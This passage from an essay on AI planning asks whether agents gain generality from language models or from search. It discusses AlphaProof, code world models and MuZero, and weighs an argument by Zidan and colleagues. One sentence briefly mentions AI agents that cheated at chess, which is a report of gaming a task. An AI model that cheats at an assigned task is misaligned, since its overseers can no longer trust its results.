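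One could also argue that generality came from language models and that search was added afterwards. AlphaProof and the code world models fit this account well. The language model supplies knowledge of proofs or card games, and search makes the use of that knowledge more reliable. The agents that cheated at chess also got their wider range of action from language models and tools, not from searching over moves.

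Zidan and colleagues disagree, at least about language models on their own. They argue that such models have no lasting picture of the world, reason poorly about causes and struggle with long plans. Their examples are GPT-4 and o1, which are well behind current models, so this evidence is weak. A stronger objection is that a language model can write the rules of a game only if somebody can describe them or they resemble something in its training data. Otherwise, a program has to learn from experience what its actions do, as MuZero does.

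Replacing the hand-coded rules therefore brought engines closer to general agents in one respect, by letting them plan in environments that nobody has described to them. It didn't give them a wider choice of actions or goals. So far, systems have gained that wider choice mainly from language models, or from training on many possible goals instead of a single reward.
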